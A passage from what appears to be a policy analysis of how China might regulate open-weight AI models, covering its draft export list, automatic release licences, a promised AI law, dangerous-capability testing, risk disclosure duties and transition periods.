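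However, the ministries could also use the catalogue to restrict an AI model that threatens human health or biosecurity. In the same draft, they cite those threats as the reason for proposing to ban exports of certain technology involving pathogens. The legal basis is also firmer than it is for filing, because the Foreign Trade Law expressly allows the commerce ministry, with other departments, to decide which technologies companies may not export. A short amendment could make the automatic licence for open weights depend on a dangerous-capability test.

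### The undecided policy on open weights

That amendment would require Beijing to decide how much risk it will accept from open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the danger after Xi Jinping encouraged open source in Shanghai in July. Webster points out that Xi's next proposal was about security and control, and that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed.

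Openness has considerable benefits. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because users supply their own computing power.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy. Running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the state closely monitors the platforms a dissident would have to use to reach people. Webster thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more likely trigger. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego quoted by Shen (2026), similarly expects that China may come to find such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

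Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must not have considered them an unacceptable risk. This follows only if officials knew what the models could do. One ChinaTalk writer thinks the government does not seem to monitor new models for hacking or biological skills. In that case, the releases reflect a lack of information more than a tolerance for risk, and Beijing could change course after a single alarming test, which may be less likely if it had already weighed the risk.

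Officials discussed limits on open models in the summer, but in the October draft they proposed to license their release automatically, which favours openness for now. Because they kept open releases within the licensing system instead of exempting them, they can withdraw the automatic licence without creating a new procedure if they later decide that a model is too dangerous to publish.

### The law that officials have promised

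China's planned AI law could reach further than export controls. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would speed up AI legislation. According to 凤凰网, the plans include safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI, and rules for its most important uses. The same announcement included a duty to disclose risks and incidents, transition periods and sandboxes.

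Wang also said that China would keep encouraging open AI development and called on countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities. The reports that AiSeek summarises include neither the text of the rules nor a date for them. Of the plans below, only the export list has a public official draft.

| Measure | Status | Possible effect on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of listed AI exports | In force since October 16, 2026 | Officials learn of a planned release |
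| Export list with model thresholds | Official draft; comments closed on November 15 | Could block private transfers abroad, but open releases get automatic licences |
| National AI law | Announced | Could give a regulator power to delay a release |
| Life-cycle safety standards | Announced | Could require tests during development |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Announced | Could make developers report dangerous test results |
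| Three tiers for open-source AI | Proposed by legal experts | Could keep the most sensitive models closed |

### Provisions that would close the gap

The most important provision would be a power in the AI law to stop a developer from releasing a model, including its weights, until the model passes a dangerous-capability test. Parliament can create this power, but the CAC probably cannot do so alone. The law could leave the tests and thresholds to technical standards, which experts could update every few months.

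Life-cycle standards would help if they applied to models that companies use only in-house, which filing does not cover. They would also have to name the capabilities that developers must test for, such as hacking and helping to make pathogens, and require tests with the model's refusals removed. A standard that tested only for illegal content would have the same weakness as filing, even if it covered the whole life cycle.

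The duty to disclose "risks" could be very useful if it covered dangerous capabilities revealed by testing. A developer that discovered before launch that its model could hack into hospital computer systems would then have to tell the authorities while they could still act. If the final wording covers only incidents and software flaws, the authorities will usually learn about a dangerous model after it has done harm. The duty also needs a named agency to receive reports, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report.

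Transition periods could undo much of this. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and in August announced GLM-5.3, which is far better at hacking. If the law gave companies two years to adapt, a developer working at that pace could publish the weights of a dozen new models before the first mandatory test. A long transition is reasonable for a small company that has to rewrite its privacy policy, but the few developers with frontier models could start testing much sooner.
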